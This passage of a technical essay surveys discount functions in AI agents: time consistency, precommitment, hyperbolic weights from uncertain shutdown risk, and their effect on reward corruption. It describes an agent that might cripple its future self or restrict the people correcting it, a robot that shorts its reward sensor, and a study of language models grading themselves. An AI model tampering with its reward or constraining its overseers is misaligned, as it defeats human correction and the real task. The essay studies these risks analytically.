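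An agent might also have such weights because it faces a constant risk of shutdown but does not know how large the risk is. Averaging the survival probability over its beliefs about the risk can give exactly (1+αt)^(−β), a formula that Strulik takes from Martin Weitzman's work on disagreement over discount rates. If the agent's best guess is 5 per cent per step, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, then α is about 0.025 and β about 2. An agent that survives for 40 steps will lower its estimate to about 2.5 per cent and become more patient. Its early plans already allow for this, because its plan for a later step matters only if it survives to that step. The probability of reaching step t, given survival to step k, is Strulik's D(k,t), so the agent is time consistent (own calculation).

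Power discounting needs a reliable clock. If somebody restarts a power discounter with β = 2 at age 1,000 and sets its age to 10, the weight of a reward ten steps ahead, relative to a reward now, falls from 0.98 to 0.25, and the agent may abandon projects it was about to finish. Miller and Yampolskiy describe an agent that sends a copy of itself to another solar system at high speed. Because of time dilation, the copy returns younger than the original and may prefer different trade-offs. A geometric discounter has neither problem, because it assigns the same relative weights at every age.

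### Three properties that are easy to confuse

The human experiments described above measured choices at different delays, which do not by themselves show that anyone abandons a plan. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes three properties. Preferences are stationary if, on a given day, adding the same delay to both options never changes the choice. They are time invariant if the same pair of delays leads to the same choice on any day. They are time consistent if the ranking of two dated rewards stays the same as the dates approach.

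Halevy proves that any two of these properties imply the third. For example, suppose an agent's preferences are invariant and consistent, and today it prefers one reward in two days to another in five. By invariance, a week from now it will still prefer the first reward in two days to the second in five. By consistency, it must already have that preference today, when those rewards are nine and twelve days away. Adding a week to both delays does not change its choice, so its preferences are stationary.

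The table applies the definitions to the main discount functions (own calculation).

| Discount function | Stationary | Time invariant | Time consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | yes | yes | yes |
| Hyperbolic | no | yes | no |
| Constant horizon | no | yes | no |
| Power | no | no | yes |
| Fixed lifetime | no | no | yes |

Strotz's result does not apply to power discounting, because power discounting is not time-invariant. If a designer wants an agent to treat the same delays alike at every age, they have to choose between geometric discounting and inconsistency.

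Halevy tested the three properties on students at the University of British Columbia. They chose between an immediate payment of $10 or $100 and a slightly different amount a week later, and then made the same choice for payments starting in four weeks. Four weeks later, they chose again. More than half were time consistent, but only three quarters of those had stationary preferences. About half of the inconsistent students did have stationary preferences, so hyperbolic discounting cannot explain their inconsistency. Halevy suggests that some of them needed cash unexpectedly. The experiment covers only a few weeks and small sums, but it weakens the case for hyperbolic discounting as the general explanation of broken plans.

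Stationarity is a doubtful ideal. The blog post *Time consistency and stationarity* gives the example of someone who likes wine occasionally but not every day. This person may want wine today, having had none yesterday, but not in ten days, because they expect to have wine the day before. This violates stationarity, but the person today and the person in ten days agree about both occasions. A reinforcement learning agent can represent such tastes in its rewards without changing its discount weights. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a diner who prefers pizza to Chinese food but dislikes eating the same thing two nights in a row, so the reward for pizza is lower if the last meal was pizza.

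### An agent that never stops

Inconsistency can leave an agent with no reward. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent moves along a chain and can stop at any step. Stopping at step t gives a reward of t/(t+1), so the reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, and 3/4 at the third. Moving on gives no reward, and there are no further rewards after stopping.

An agent with a constant horizon of H = 2 counts only the rewards at the present step and the next. At the first step, it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and moves on, planning to stop there. At the second step, its horizon includes the third step's reward of 3/4, so it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and moves on again. The next reward is always slightly larger, so the agent keeps moving on and never earns anything.

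A geometric agent with γ = 0.9 does better. At the first step, it values stopping at each of the first four steps at 0.500, 0.600, 0.608 and 0.583, and later steps at less, so it plans to stop at the third. At the second step, it values stopping immediately at 0.667, waiting one more step at 0.675 and waiting two at 0.648, so it keeps to the plan. At the third step, it values stopping at 0.75 and waiting at 0.72, so it stops and collects 3/4 (own calculation).

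A quadratic agent also keeps to its plan, but the plan depends on the agent's age when it enters the chain. An agent that enters at age 1 is so impatient that it takes a reward of 1/2 immediately. If it enters at age 100, it waits until the seventh step and collects 7/8 (own calculation).

The first agent, which looks two steps ahead, never stops because its window moves forward with each step and the largest reward it can see is always at the far edge. A constant-horizon agent that looks 1,000 steps ahead never stops either, for the same reason. With H = 1, the agent sees only the present reward and takes 1/2 immediately. An agent with a fixed lifetime of 50 steps also weighs all visible rewards equally, but the end of its window stays fixed, so it stops at step 50 for 50/51 (own calculation). Hutter's immortal agent without discounting also waits forever, though for a different reason.

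Constant horizons are common in practice. Programs for two-player games often search a fixed number of moves ahead and choose the best sequence they find. Lattimore and Hutter remark that serious inconsistency seems rare in such programs, presumably because few games have rewards arranged like the chain. An agent with a broader range of tasks is more likely to meet such an arrangement, and simulated agents with inconsistent weights do procrastinate.

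### When the weights are nearly consistent

No real program stores its discount weights exactly, and rounding errors make a geometric agent technically inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a small error cannot lead to an endless delay, a concern raised by the chain.

They measure the cost from the standpoint of the first self, meaning the agent at age 1 with its first set of weights. The loss is the value of the best policy under those weights, minus the value of what the agent will actually do if each later self follows its own weights. They call this loss regret. Unlike the regret in Leike's theorem, it is discounted. For successive ages, let

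Δ(k) = |d(k,k+1) − d(k+1,k+1)| + |d(k,k+2) − d(k+1,k+2)| + …

be the total difference between the weights that the two selves give to future rewards. Then

loss ≤ ε + Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T−1),

where T is a step after which the remaining rewards are worth at most ε to the first self, whatever the agent does. Small differences therefore cause a small loss, unless they accumulate over a very long stretch. Since rescaling a later self's weights leaves its choices unchanged, one can first scale each set to match its predecessor as closely as possible. For a consistent agent, every Δ(k) is then zero.

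The theorem is most useful for agents that search to a fixed depth. Suppose an agent has consistent weights w(t) but computes values only N steps ahead. Between ages k and k+1, the only change is that the agent also considers step k+N, which has weight w(k+N). Adding these weights over all ages shows that the first self loses no more through later changes of plan than the combined weight of all rewards from step N onwards. For γ = 0.95 and N = 100, that is about 0.6 per cent of the total discount weight. The first self could lose at most a similar amount from the rewards it never considered (own calculation).

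The theorem also explains why the constant horizon does so badly. Each newly visible step has the full weight of 1, so the differences are as large as possible, and the bound allows the first self to lose everything. A geometric agent with γ = 0.9 that looks only two steps ahead gives the newly visible reward a weight of 0.9 relative to the present one. In the chain, that small discount is enough to make the agent stop at the third step, where it compares 0.75 with 0.72, just as it would with unlimited foresight (own calculation).

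Under power discounting, a fixed search depth guarantees less as the agent ages. A search of 100 steps covers 99 per cent of a quadratic agent's discount weight at age 1, but only 9 per cent at age 1,000 (own calculation). To keep the loss small for its later selves, the agent has to search deeper as it ages.

Lattimore and Hutter show that the bound is close to the best possible. They construct an agent that gives no weight to the reward at the present step and full weight to later rewards, up to a deadline. It can start a steady stream of rewards at any time, but waiting one step makes the stream slightly better. At each step the agent puts off starting, until the deadline passes and its loss is almost as large as the bound allows.

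### Naive and sophisticated agents

The agents discussed so far are all naive. At every step, a naive agent computes the best plan under its present weights and takes the first action, wrongly assuming that its later selves will carry out the rest. Miller and Yampolskiy give the example of a person who prefers to play video games today and clean their room tomorrow, and who has the same preference the next day. Strotz called such people spendthrifts because they keep resolving to start saving next month.

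A sophisticated agent predicts what its later selves will do. Strotz identified two strategies for such an agent. The first is precommitment, which means restricting its own future options or attaching a penalty to the wrong choice. His epigraph is from the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he cannot follow the Sirens. Strotz himself chose to receive his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. Lattimore and Hutter's example is a recovering alcoholic who pours their alcohol away in the morning, knowing that by evening they will want to drink it despite the later harm.

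If precommitment is impossible, the agent can use the second strategy, which Strotz called consistent planning. The agent rules out every plan its later selves would not follow and picks the best of the rest. For example, the person with the untidy room might clean half of it today.

An example from Lattimore and Hutter shows the difference. An agent can take a reward of 4 now and nothing afterwards, or take 1 now and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 at the second step and nothing at the third, or 1 at the second step and 3 at the third. The agent's self at the first step weights the three steps 2, 1 and 2. Its self at the second step weights the remaining two steps 3 and 1.

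| Rewards at the three steps | Value to the first self | Value of steps 2 and 3 to the second self |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

A naive agent continues because it expects the outcome worth 9, but at the second step it takes the 3 and ends up with an outcome worth 5 to its first self. A sophisticated agent uses backward induction, working from the last decision to the first. It predicts that its second self would take the 3, which makes continuing worth only 5, so it takes the 4 immediately, for a value of 8.

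In the table, the first self would get 9 instead of 8 if it could force the second to wait, so it would give up as much as 1 unit of its own value to be able to precommit (own calculation). The second self prefers 9 to 6, so it would give up as much as 3 units of its own value to escape the commitment. Strotz expected such regret, since a commitment that nobody later regretted would have served no purpose.

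Strotz thought that people precommit less often than one might expect because the future is uncertain and they value keeping their options open. An artificial agent faces the same trade-off but may have more drastic ways to precommit. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it might reduce its future self's intelligence or resources, or corrupt the information its future self will receive, so that deferring to the old plan becomes the safest choice. An agent with access to its own code might also rewrite its discount function. These are speculations about a hypothetical system, but the incentive behind them is present even in the three-step example. This is a concern for operators because an agent that restricts its future self may also restrict the people who want to correct it.

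### A game between successive selves

Lattimore and Hutter treat consistent planning in general by modeling the agent as a game with one player for each time step. Player k chooses only the action at step k and weights the resulting rewards by d(k,t). A solution is a policy in which no player can do better by changing its own action, given what the others will do. This must hold after every possible history, including those the policy would never produce. Such a solution is called a subgame perfect equilibrium.

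If the game ends after a known number of steps, backward induction finds an equilibrium, but an agent that may run forever has no last decision to start from. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium policy still exists if the agent has finitely many actions and observations at each step and the weighted value of very distant rewards tends to zero.

The proof cuts the game off after n steps by setting all later rewards to zero, and solves this shorter game by backward induction. Doing so for every n gives an infinite list of policies. There are only finitely many ways to choose the first action, so infinitely many policies on the list must agree on it. Among those, infinitely many must also agree on what to do at the second step after each possible history, and so on. Following these agreements step by step defines a single policy for the endless game. No player can gain by departing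 from this policy, because rewards beyond a large enough n hardly matter, so the player would also gain in a shortened game, which the policies on the list rule out.

This guarantee depends on time moving in steps. *Failure of Smooth Pasting Principle and Nonexistence of Equilibrium Stopping Rules* (2018) studies agents in continuous time that must decide when to stop. Their discount functions are averages of geometric ones, a class that includes hyperbolic discounting. In some of these problems, no equilibrium stopping rule exists.

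Equilibrium behaviour can differ from anything that a fixed set of discount weights would produce. If the tempting reward at the second step of the three-step example is reduced from 3 to 1, the second self prefers to wait for the final 3, so the first self can safely continue. In both versions, the first self in effect chooses between the rewards 4, 0, 0 and the rewards 1, 1, 3. It picks the first stream in the original version and the second in the modified one because the tempting reward has changed, even though the agent never takes that reward in either version. No fixed set of weights can produce both choices, because it would have to rank each stream above the other.

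A designer cannot count on sophistication to turn a hyperbolic agent into a geometric one. Strotz had argued that a consistent planner would act like a geometric discounter whose constant rate equals its true discount rate for the immediate future. For a hyperbolic agent with κ = 0.1, that would mean γ of about 0.905 (own calculation). Drouhin reports that Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that Strotz was wrong.

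Another difficulty is that a game can have several equilibria. In the chain, the agent with a horizon of two steps has exactly two, one in which it stops at every odd step and one in which it stops at every even step. If the next self will stop, the present self prefers to wait for the larger reward. If the next self will move on, the following reward lies outside the present self's window, so the present self stops now. Stopping and moving on must therefore alternate. The agent stops at once for 1/2 under the odd rule and at the second step for 2/3 under the even rule. A longer window of H steps gives H equilibria, one for each possible first stop from step 1 to step H (own calculation).

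Sophistication keeps this agent from earning nothing only if its selves agree on which equilibrium to follow. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self can choose, since it moves first, and that it should pick the even rule to get the 2/3. However, the second self could reason the same way. It would rather switch to the odd rule, move on, and let the third self stop for 3/4. If every self can choose the equilibrium again, the agent is back to moving on forever. It needs some way to bind its later selves to the first choice, which is itself a form of precommitment. It must also know in advance the weights all its later selves will use.

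Lattimore and Hutter found surprisingly little research on how players should choose among such equilibria, and they see this as a reason to use time-consistent weights from the start. With those weights, the agent's present and future selves rank outcomes the same way, every equilibrium has the same value, and an agent that simply maximises its own discounted reward loses nothing by assuming it will keep to its plan.

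## Hyperbolic and power discounting in working agents

Hyperbolic weights can make an agent abandon its plans, but they follow from a reasonable belief about risk. An agent may know that something could end its existence at any step without knowing how likely this is.

### An unknown risk of death

An agent that discounts only because of a constant risk of death at rate λ has a discount factor of γ = e^(−λ), since its chance of surviving t steps is e^(−λt).

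In 1998, Peter Sozou asked what such an agent should do if it does not know λ. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, set out his derivation. The agent believes that λ follows an exponential distribution with mean κ, which makes small risks more likely than large ones. Averaging the chance of survival over this belief gives

S(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/κ)·e^(−λ/κ)·e^(−λt) dλ = (1/κ)/(1/κ + t) = 1/(1+κt).

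An example with two possible rates shows why the curve flattens. Suppose λ is equally likely to be 1 or 9 per cent. The chance of surviving for 100 steps is 37 per cent at the low rate and about 0.01 per cent at the high rate, which averages to 18 per cent. At a known rate of 5 per cent, the chance would be 0.7 per cent (own calculation). Almost all the agent's chance of reaching step 100 comes from the low rate, so it discounts distant rewards as if the low rate were the true one.

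Other beliefs give other discount curves. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, use a gamma distribution for the belief. It includes the exponential distribution as a special case and gives the weights (1+αt)^(−β) that Strulik took from Weitzman. They prove that the agent's total value is finite for bounded rewards if β is above 1. Under Sozou's belief, β equals 1, and an agent that earns a steady reward expects an infinite total.

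### What an agent learns by surviving

As in the earlier example of an unknown shutdown risk, an agent that survives should lower its estimate of the risk. After s steps, Sozou's agent should still have an exponential belief about λ, but with a mean of κ/(1+κs) instead of κ. Its weight for a reward n steps ahead is then

(1+κs)/(1+κ(s+n)) = S(s+n)/S(s).

These are the agent's initial weights divided by S(s). The curve therefore starts when the agent is created and never restarts, so the agent is time consistent.

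In the earlier example, an agent with κ = 0.1 per day planned to wait for $50 but took $20 available three weeks sooner. If the agent updates its belief as it survives, its κ will have fallen to about 0.0009 by the time the $20 is due, three years later. The $50 is then worth $49 to it, or 2.45 times the $20. This ratio is the same throughout the three years, so the agent's preference never reverses (own calculation).

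An agent that restarts its discount curve at every step behaves as if it kept forgetting that it had survived. Restarting would not be justified even if the environment drew a new hazard rate λ at every step, because the chance of surviving each step would then always be 1/(1+κ), and the agent should discount geometrically (own calculation).

Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves a more general result about agents that update their beliefs about survival correctly. If their time preference, apart from the risk of death, depends only on delay, they are time consistent exactly when that preference is geometric, whatever the pattern of risk. A time-consistent agent discounts distant rewards less steeply than near ones exactly when the risk of death falls over time. Human mortality rises with age after childhood, so Halevy also considers the risk that somebody breaks a promise to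 pay, and the possibility that people learn from surviving that they are robust.

Schultheis and colleagues computed the best policy for an investor with a gamma belief. The investor spends its income at first and begins to invest once it has survived long enough to consider the risk low. They call this change a preference reversal, although the investor planned it from the start.

In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin trace such confusion to two uses of the term "hyperbolic discounting". Some authors mean that people are more patient about distant pairs of rewards than about near pairs, which Sozou's model explains. Others mean that people change their minds as the same pair of rewards gets closer, which the model does not predict. Dasgupta and Maskin expect Sozou's agent to become even more resolved with time. In the example above, the ratio of the two values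 stays constant, although the difference between them grows.

Their own explanation for changes of mind is that rewards sometimes arrive early. Suppose a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush, worth 10 and due to ripen on day 10, or a blackberry bush, worth 15 and due on day 20. Each bush has a 4 per cent chance of ripening on any earlier day, and crows may come at a rate of 10 per cent a day and eat everything. On day 0, the raspberries are worth 4.7 and the blackberries 5.6. If neither has ripened by day 10, the raspberries are worth 10 and the blackberries 8.2 (own calculation). The bird gains by switching to the raspberries, because an early blackberry harvest has become less likely. An observer who did not know about early ripening might conclude that the bird was inconsistent.

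### Patient agents with poor forecasts

Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, obtain hyperbolic behaviour from an agent that doesn't discount at all. The agent cares equally about every date but has to estimate how good a future event will be. It receives a noisy signal s of the event's true value, and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t. Because the agent knows this, it moves its estimate towards the average value μ of similar events. With normally distributed values and noise, its best estimate is

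μ + D(t)·(s−μ), where D(t) = 1/(1+αt).

The constant α is the variance of the noise at a delay of one step, divided by the variance of the true values. If μ is zero, an event worth u appears, on average, to be worth D(t)·u. With α = 0.1, an event worth 3 that is ten steps away appears, on average, to be worth 1.5.

Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a driver who sees a distant pothole. Swerving costs 2 and hitting the pothole costs 4, but most potholes are small, with an average cost of 1. If the noise in the driver's perception has nine times the variance of the true costs, the driver estimates the damage at 1.3 on average, drives on and hits the pothole. The driver makes this mistake because the damage is hard to judge from a distance, not because they care less about it.

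The resemblance to discounting is imperfect. If similar events are worth 1 on average, an event worth 0.5 looks better the further away it is.

This agent changes its mind as rewards approach, like a naive hyperbolic discounter, because the noise depends on the remaining delay. However, it would not give up any reward to bind its future self, which has the same aims and better information. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys acted as if they discounted by 10 per cent per second in an abstract computer task, but hardly discounted in a foraging task with similar timing. A fixed preference for early rewards would not explain this difference. If an artificial agent is short-sighted because of poor forecasts, it will become more far-sighted as its forecasts improve, even if its discount function stays the same.

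### Learning many geometric values at once

Standard learning algorithms cannot use hyperbolic weights directly. The Bellman update works because multiplying the weights 1, γ, γ² by γ gives γ, γ², γ³, which are the weights one step later. Hyperbolic weights with κ = 1 are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and no single factor turns 1, 1/2, 1/3 into 1/2, 1/3, 1/4.

Fedus and colleagues solve this by rewriting Sozou's average in terms of γ:

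1/(1+κt) = ∫₀¹ w(γ)·γᵗ dγ, with w(γ) = (1/κ)·γ^(1/κ−1).

A hyperbolic discount is an average of geometric discounts with weights w. Since value is a sum of rewards weighted by the discount, a policy's hyperbolic value is the same weighted average of its geometric values. The agent learns values for a limited set of discount factors γ at once, each with the ordinary update, and combines them using w. The values share one neural network, which has a small separate output for each γ.

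The equation holds for a fixed policy. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) write the estimate as an average of the best geometric values for each γ, and these values may assume different later actions. Suppose an agent can take either 1 at the next step or 1.5 at the step after. Under hyperbolic discounting with κ = 1, both options are worth 0.5 now. Averaging the value of the better option for each γ gives 0.57, which is more than any policy can achieve (own calculation).

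Fedus and colleagues first tested their method in Pathworld, where the agent's only decision is which path to take. Path i is i² steps long and has a reward of i at the end. In each episode, the environment draws a hidden death rate from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. The best choices are paths 4 and 5, both worth 2.22. A geometric agent with γ = 0.975 correctly picks path 4 but undervalues long paths. It values path 10 at 0.80 and path 1 at 0.98, when they are worth 1.67 and 0.95, so it would wrongly prefer path 1 to path 10 (own calculation).

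The hyperbolic agent's estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for the geometric agents. This advantage depended on the agent having the right belief about the risk. When κ was half the correct value, its error rose to 0.814. When the death rates came from a uniform distribution instead, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, only slightly better than the 0.266 of the geometric agent with γ = 0.975.

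The researchers then added the method to Rainbow, a strong agent for Atari games, and improved its results in 14 of 19 games. But a control agent that learned the same set of values and acted on a single geometrically discounted value did about as well. The benefit therefore seems to come from learning to predict rewards over several horizons, and acting hyperbolically seems to have added little.

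### Making the combined agent consistent

Fedus and colleagues' agent combines its values with the same weights at every step, so its hyperbolic discount curve restarts each time. *Decoupling Time and Risk* corrects this by multiplying the weight on each γ by γᵗ after t steps and rescaling the weights to sum to 1. A surviving agent would update its beliefs about the death rate in the same way. With the two possible death rates of 1 and 9 per cent, the weight on the low rate rises from 50 to 98 per cent after 50 steps (own calculation).

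With a finite set of discount factors γ, the largest eventually receives nearly all the weight, and the agent's discounting becomes almost geometric. If the largest γ is 0.99, the effective horizon cannot exceed 69 steps. With exact hyperbolic weights measured from the agent's first step, the horizon would keep growing (own calculation).

The paper compares the corrected agent with the inconsistent version on 50 Atari games, using the same hyperbolic discount function for both. The corrected agent did better in 39 games, with a mean improvement of 40 per cent and a median of 18 per cent. Each agent trained for 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual number, with three runs per game. The paper does not claim to match the best Atari agents.

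The corrected agent kept a considerable advantage even when the inconsistent agent also received the elapsed time as an input, so access to this information does not explain the result. But the correction also makes the agent more patient as the game goes on, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of consistency from the benefit of looking further ahead late in the game.

### A simulated procrastinator

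Atari agents have to learn their environment, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of discounting. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem by simulating an agent that knows its environment exactly. The simulations use AIXIjs, a web platform for demonstrating theoretical agents.

At each step, the agent can take a reward of 4, which returns it to the start, or move along a circuit for no reward. The sixth move in a row earns 1,000. The agent plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the most promising. It plans ten steps ahead, or seven with power discounting. The table gives the results over 200 steps.

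| Discount function | Behaviour | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ up to 0.4 | Always took the 4 | 792 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.5 | Switched erratically between the two | not given |
| Geometric, γ from 0.6 | Always went for the 1,000 | 33,000 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1.8 | Planned to leave after one more step, but never left | 792 |
| Power, β = 1.01 | Took the 4 for about 100 steps, then increasingly went for the 1,000 | 15,412 |

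At every step, the hyperbolic agent with κ = 1.8 planned to take the 4 once more and then set out for the 1,000. The researchers counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from the plan made one step earlier, and all 200 of this agent's actions did. They found no inconsistent actions under geometric or power discounting, as the theory predicts.

However, the printed κ values do not fit the formula. In the full paper, agents with κ above 1.8 were far-sighted and those with lower values short-sighted, although a larger κ should make an agent more impatient. The conference abstract by Lamont and colleagues reports the opposite, which matches the direction of the effect the formula predicts but not its size. The researchers tested κ values from 1 to 3. Even at κ = 3, the reward of 1,000 arrives five steps after the first move and is worth 1,000/16, or about 62, so the agent should set out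 immediately at every κ tested (own calculation).

The formula produces procrastination only when κ is above about 8. At κ = 10, setting out now is worth 1,000/51, or 19.6. Taking the reward of 4 first and setting out at the next step is worth 4 + 1,000/61, or 20.4. The agent faces the same comparison at every step, so it never leaves (own calculation).

The power discounter's results do not fit the formula either. With β = 1.01, the reward of 1,000 is worth about 164 even at age 1, so the agent should set out at once. For the agent to stay short-sighted for a hundred steps, β would have to be about 100 (own calculation). Lamont and colleagues had to give this agent ten times as many simulated futures as the others to avoid erratic choices, so the search or the code may have caused the delay. The geometric agents also switched late. By the formula, they should pursue the 1,000 once γ exceeds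 about 0.36 (own calculation). The experiment illustrates the kinds of behaviour that theory predicts, but it is not good evidence about which parameters cause them.

### Inferring a discount function from behaviour

An observer who knows an agent's rewards can learn about its discount function from its choices. If the agent takes a reward of 1 now when it could have 1.5 at the next step, it must weight the later reward less than two thirds as much as the present one. Schultheis and colleagues extend this idea to longer sequences of decisions. They look for the discount parameters that bring the values of two actions closest together at the point where the agent switches between them, because the values should be equal there. In two simulated problems, the fit was best near the true parameters. The method assumes that the agent acts optimally and that the observer knows its rewards and how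 its environment works.

As with the human experiments, we cannot tell from choices made on a single day whether an agent will restart its hyperbolic curve the next day or continue along it. Gabaix and Laibson identify another limit. They prove that an observer who fits a standard choice model to their patient agent's behaviour will estimate exactly the discount function 1/(1+αt), although the agent does not discount. The estimate describes the agent's choices well but is misleading about how to change them. The agent would choose more patiently if it had better information, but it would not be interested in precommitment.

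An AI system does not always need to know the exact discount function of the people it helps. Moore and colleagues simulated a system that nudges hyperbolic discounters towards a distant goal, such as completing physical therapy. When the system had to learn how the environment worked, it did better by modelling the simulated people as geometric discounters with a carefully chosen γ than by using their true discount function. The hyperbolic model predicted their values more accurately but led the system to miss more occasions when they needed a nudge. The experiments used small simulated environments and no human participants.

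*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies an observer who knows an agent's discount function and wants to infer the agent's rewards. It considers naive, sophisticated and resolute agents. Resolute agents always follow the preferences they had at the start. In the paper's example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later has a reward of 30. Under hyperbolic discounting with κ = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, but once the agent is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. A resolute agent buys the membership and exercises, a naive agent buys it and goes home, and a sophisticated agent does not buy it.

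Skalse and Abate prove that, for all three types of agent, behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward function, even with unlimited data. Their result covers nearly all environments in which every episode must end within a fixed number of steps. Suppose a second discount function differs from the agent's own in how it weights the next step relative to the present. Then, for any reward function, there is another that leads to the same behaviour under the agent's own discount function but to different behaviour under the second.

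For example, suppose a hyperbolic agent with κ = 1 can have a reward of 1 now or 1.5 at the next step. It values the later reward at 0.75, so it takes the 1, just as it would if the alternative were 0.75 now. An agent that does not discount would wait for the 1.5 but would take the 1 over 0.75 now. The hyperbolic agent's choice therefore doesn't reveal what a patient agent with the same rewards would do (own calculation).

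Skalse and Abate leave observers who assume the wrong discount function to further work, but the same example shows why this case is difficult. If the observer knows neither the rewards nor the discount function, the choice of 1 now could come from an impatient agent that gave up a later reward of 1.5 or from a patient one that gave up 0.75. To tell from such a choice whether an agent is short-sighted, an operator also needs to know what reward it expected from waiting.

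## Reward corruption and what discounting cannot change about it

The agents discussed so far receive the rewards their designers intended. Everitt and colleagues describe a house robot that does not. It discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reward. If the robot maximises observed reward, it will stay in the shower instead of cleaning the house.

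### The corrupt reward decision process

Everitt and colleagues start from a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. In their corrupt reward decision process, each state s has a true reward, and a corruption function C turns it into the observed reward:

observed reward in s = C(s, true reward in s).

C returns 1 in the shower, whatever the true reward is, and returns the true reward unchanged everywhere else. The agent does not know C. The assumption that C never changes a reward by much fails in the shower and in the boat race, where the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero or close to it.

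Regret is undiscounted, as in Leike's theorem, but it now measures lost true reward. The agent's discount function therefore affects regret only by changing the agent's actions. If the agent could be in any of several environments, its worst-case regret is its largest regret in any of them.

### Two negative results

Everitt and colleagues prove that if any true reward function can occur together with any corruption function, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

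For example, suppose the robot has 100 steps to divide between baking cakes and standing in the shower, and it observes a reward of 1 for both. In one world, baking has a true reward of 1 and showering 0. In another, the true rewards are swapped. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it bakes for x steps, it loses 100−x in the first world and x in the second, so it loses at least 50 in one of them. The worst policy loses 100 (own calculation). The general proof pairs every environment with a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1−r, while the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same.

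The theorem covers every rule for choosing actions from past observations. A discount function only helps select one of these rules, so it can't improve on the bound.

The second result adds assumptions that should help the agent. The designer may have made some states safe, so that observed and true reward always agree there. Among the remaining, risky states, at most q are corrupt. The agent can reach every state and stay in any state it likes. High true rewards are also common: at least half of the risky states, for instance, have a true reward of at least 1/2. Even so, for any q of at least 2, Everitt and colleagues construct a set of environments in which two natural Bayesian agents have a worst-case regret per step that tends to

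1 − 1/(number of risky states).

With ten risky states, this is 0.9 per step.

One of these agents maximises expected observed reward. The other treats observed reward only as evidence and maximises expected true reward. To see why both fail, suppose that the agent explores all ten states and settles in the one with an observed reward of 1. In another environment with the same observed rewards, that state has a true reward of only 0.1, while a state with an observed reward of 0.1 has a true reward of 1. Only two states are corrupt, but the agent cannot find out which. For the agent that maximises expected true reward, the proof also requires a prior under which one state can look strictly best after exploration, and nearly all priors meet this condition.

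The theorem concerns agents that add up rewards without discounting. A discount function could change how long an agent explores and which state it settles in. However, whichever state it settles in, some environment in the set produces the same observations but gives that state a true reward of 0.1 and another state a true reward of 1 (own calculation). Everitt and colleagues find ways to reduce regret, including feedback about states other than the current one and random choice among high-reward states. Neither of these changes the discount function.

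### When every discount function agrees

These results concern what an agent can learn about true reward. An agent that simply maximises observed reward may choose corruption even when it knows exactly what it is doing. Let c(t) be the observed reward at step t if the agent corrupts its reward, and h(t) the observed reward if it behaves honestly. At age k, the difference in value is

d(k,k)·[c(k) − h(k)] + d(k,k+1)·[c(k+1) − h(k+1)] + …

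If c(t) is at least h(t) at every step, no term is negative, so corruption scores at least as high as honesty under every discount function with non-negative weights. It scores strictly higher if c(t) exceeds h(t) at any step with positive weight. The same holds for uncertain rewards if the expected observed reward is at least as high under corruption at every step (own calculation).

Suppose an agent earns a reward of r per step by behaving honestly, but can switch immediately and permanently to a corrupted reward of 1 per step. Under every discount function, dividing each option's discounted return by the total discount weight gives r for honesty and 1 for corruption. The agent's patience therefore changes neither the ranking nor the size of this normalized gap. Time inconsistency doesn't prevent corruption either, because a hyperbolic agent makes the same comparison at every later step.

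Discounting can matter only if corruption lowers observed reward at some step. An agent that put all its weight on that step would prefer honesty. But the usual discount functions never give a later reward more weight than an earlier one, so with them discounting can matter only if the running total of observed reward under corruption also falls behind the honest total at some point.

For example, suppose that corruption gives rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, while honesty gives 0.5 at every step. Corruption gives 0.5 less than honesty at every second step, but its running total (1, 1, 2, 2) is never lower than honesty's (0.5, 1, 1.5, 2). An agent with a fixed lifetime compares these totals at its last step, so it never prefers honesty, however long its lifetime. Any discount weights that never increase over time are a mixture of fixed lifetimes, so an agent with such weights never prefers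 honesty either (own calculation).

### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a special case of this argument for geometric discounting. They assume that a tampering action is available in every state and always gives an observed reward of 1, while honest actions give at most r < 1 on average. An agent that takes one honest step and then tampers forever loses at least 1−r compared with an agent that tampers from the start. This minimum loss is the same for every γ in [0, 1).

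They then tested whether language models learn to tamper when they can set their own reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Training lasted 500 rounds, with 100 examples per task. There were three conditions:

- **Control:** the model answered, and an external measure of accuracy set the reward.
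- **Honest:** the model also graded its own answer, but the external measure still set the reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's own grade was the reward.

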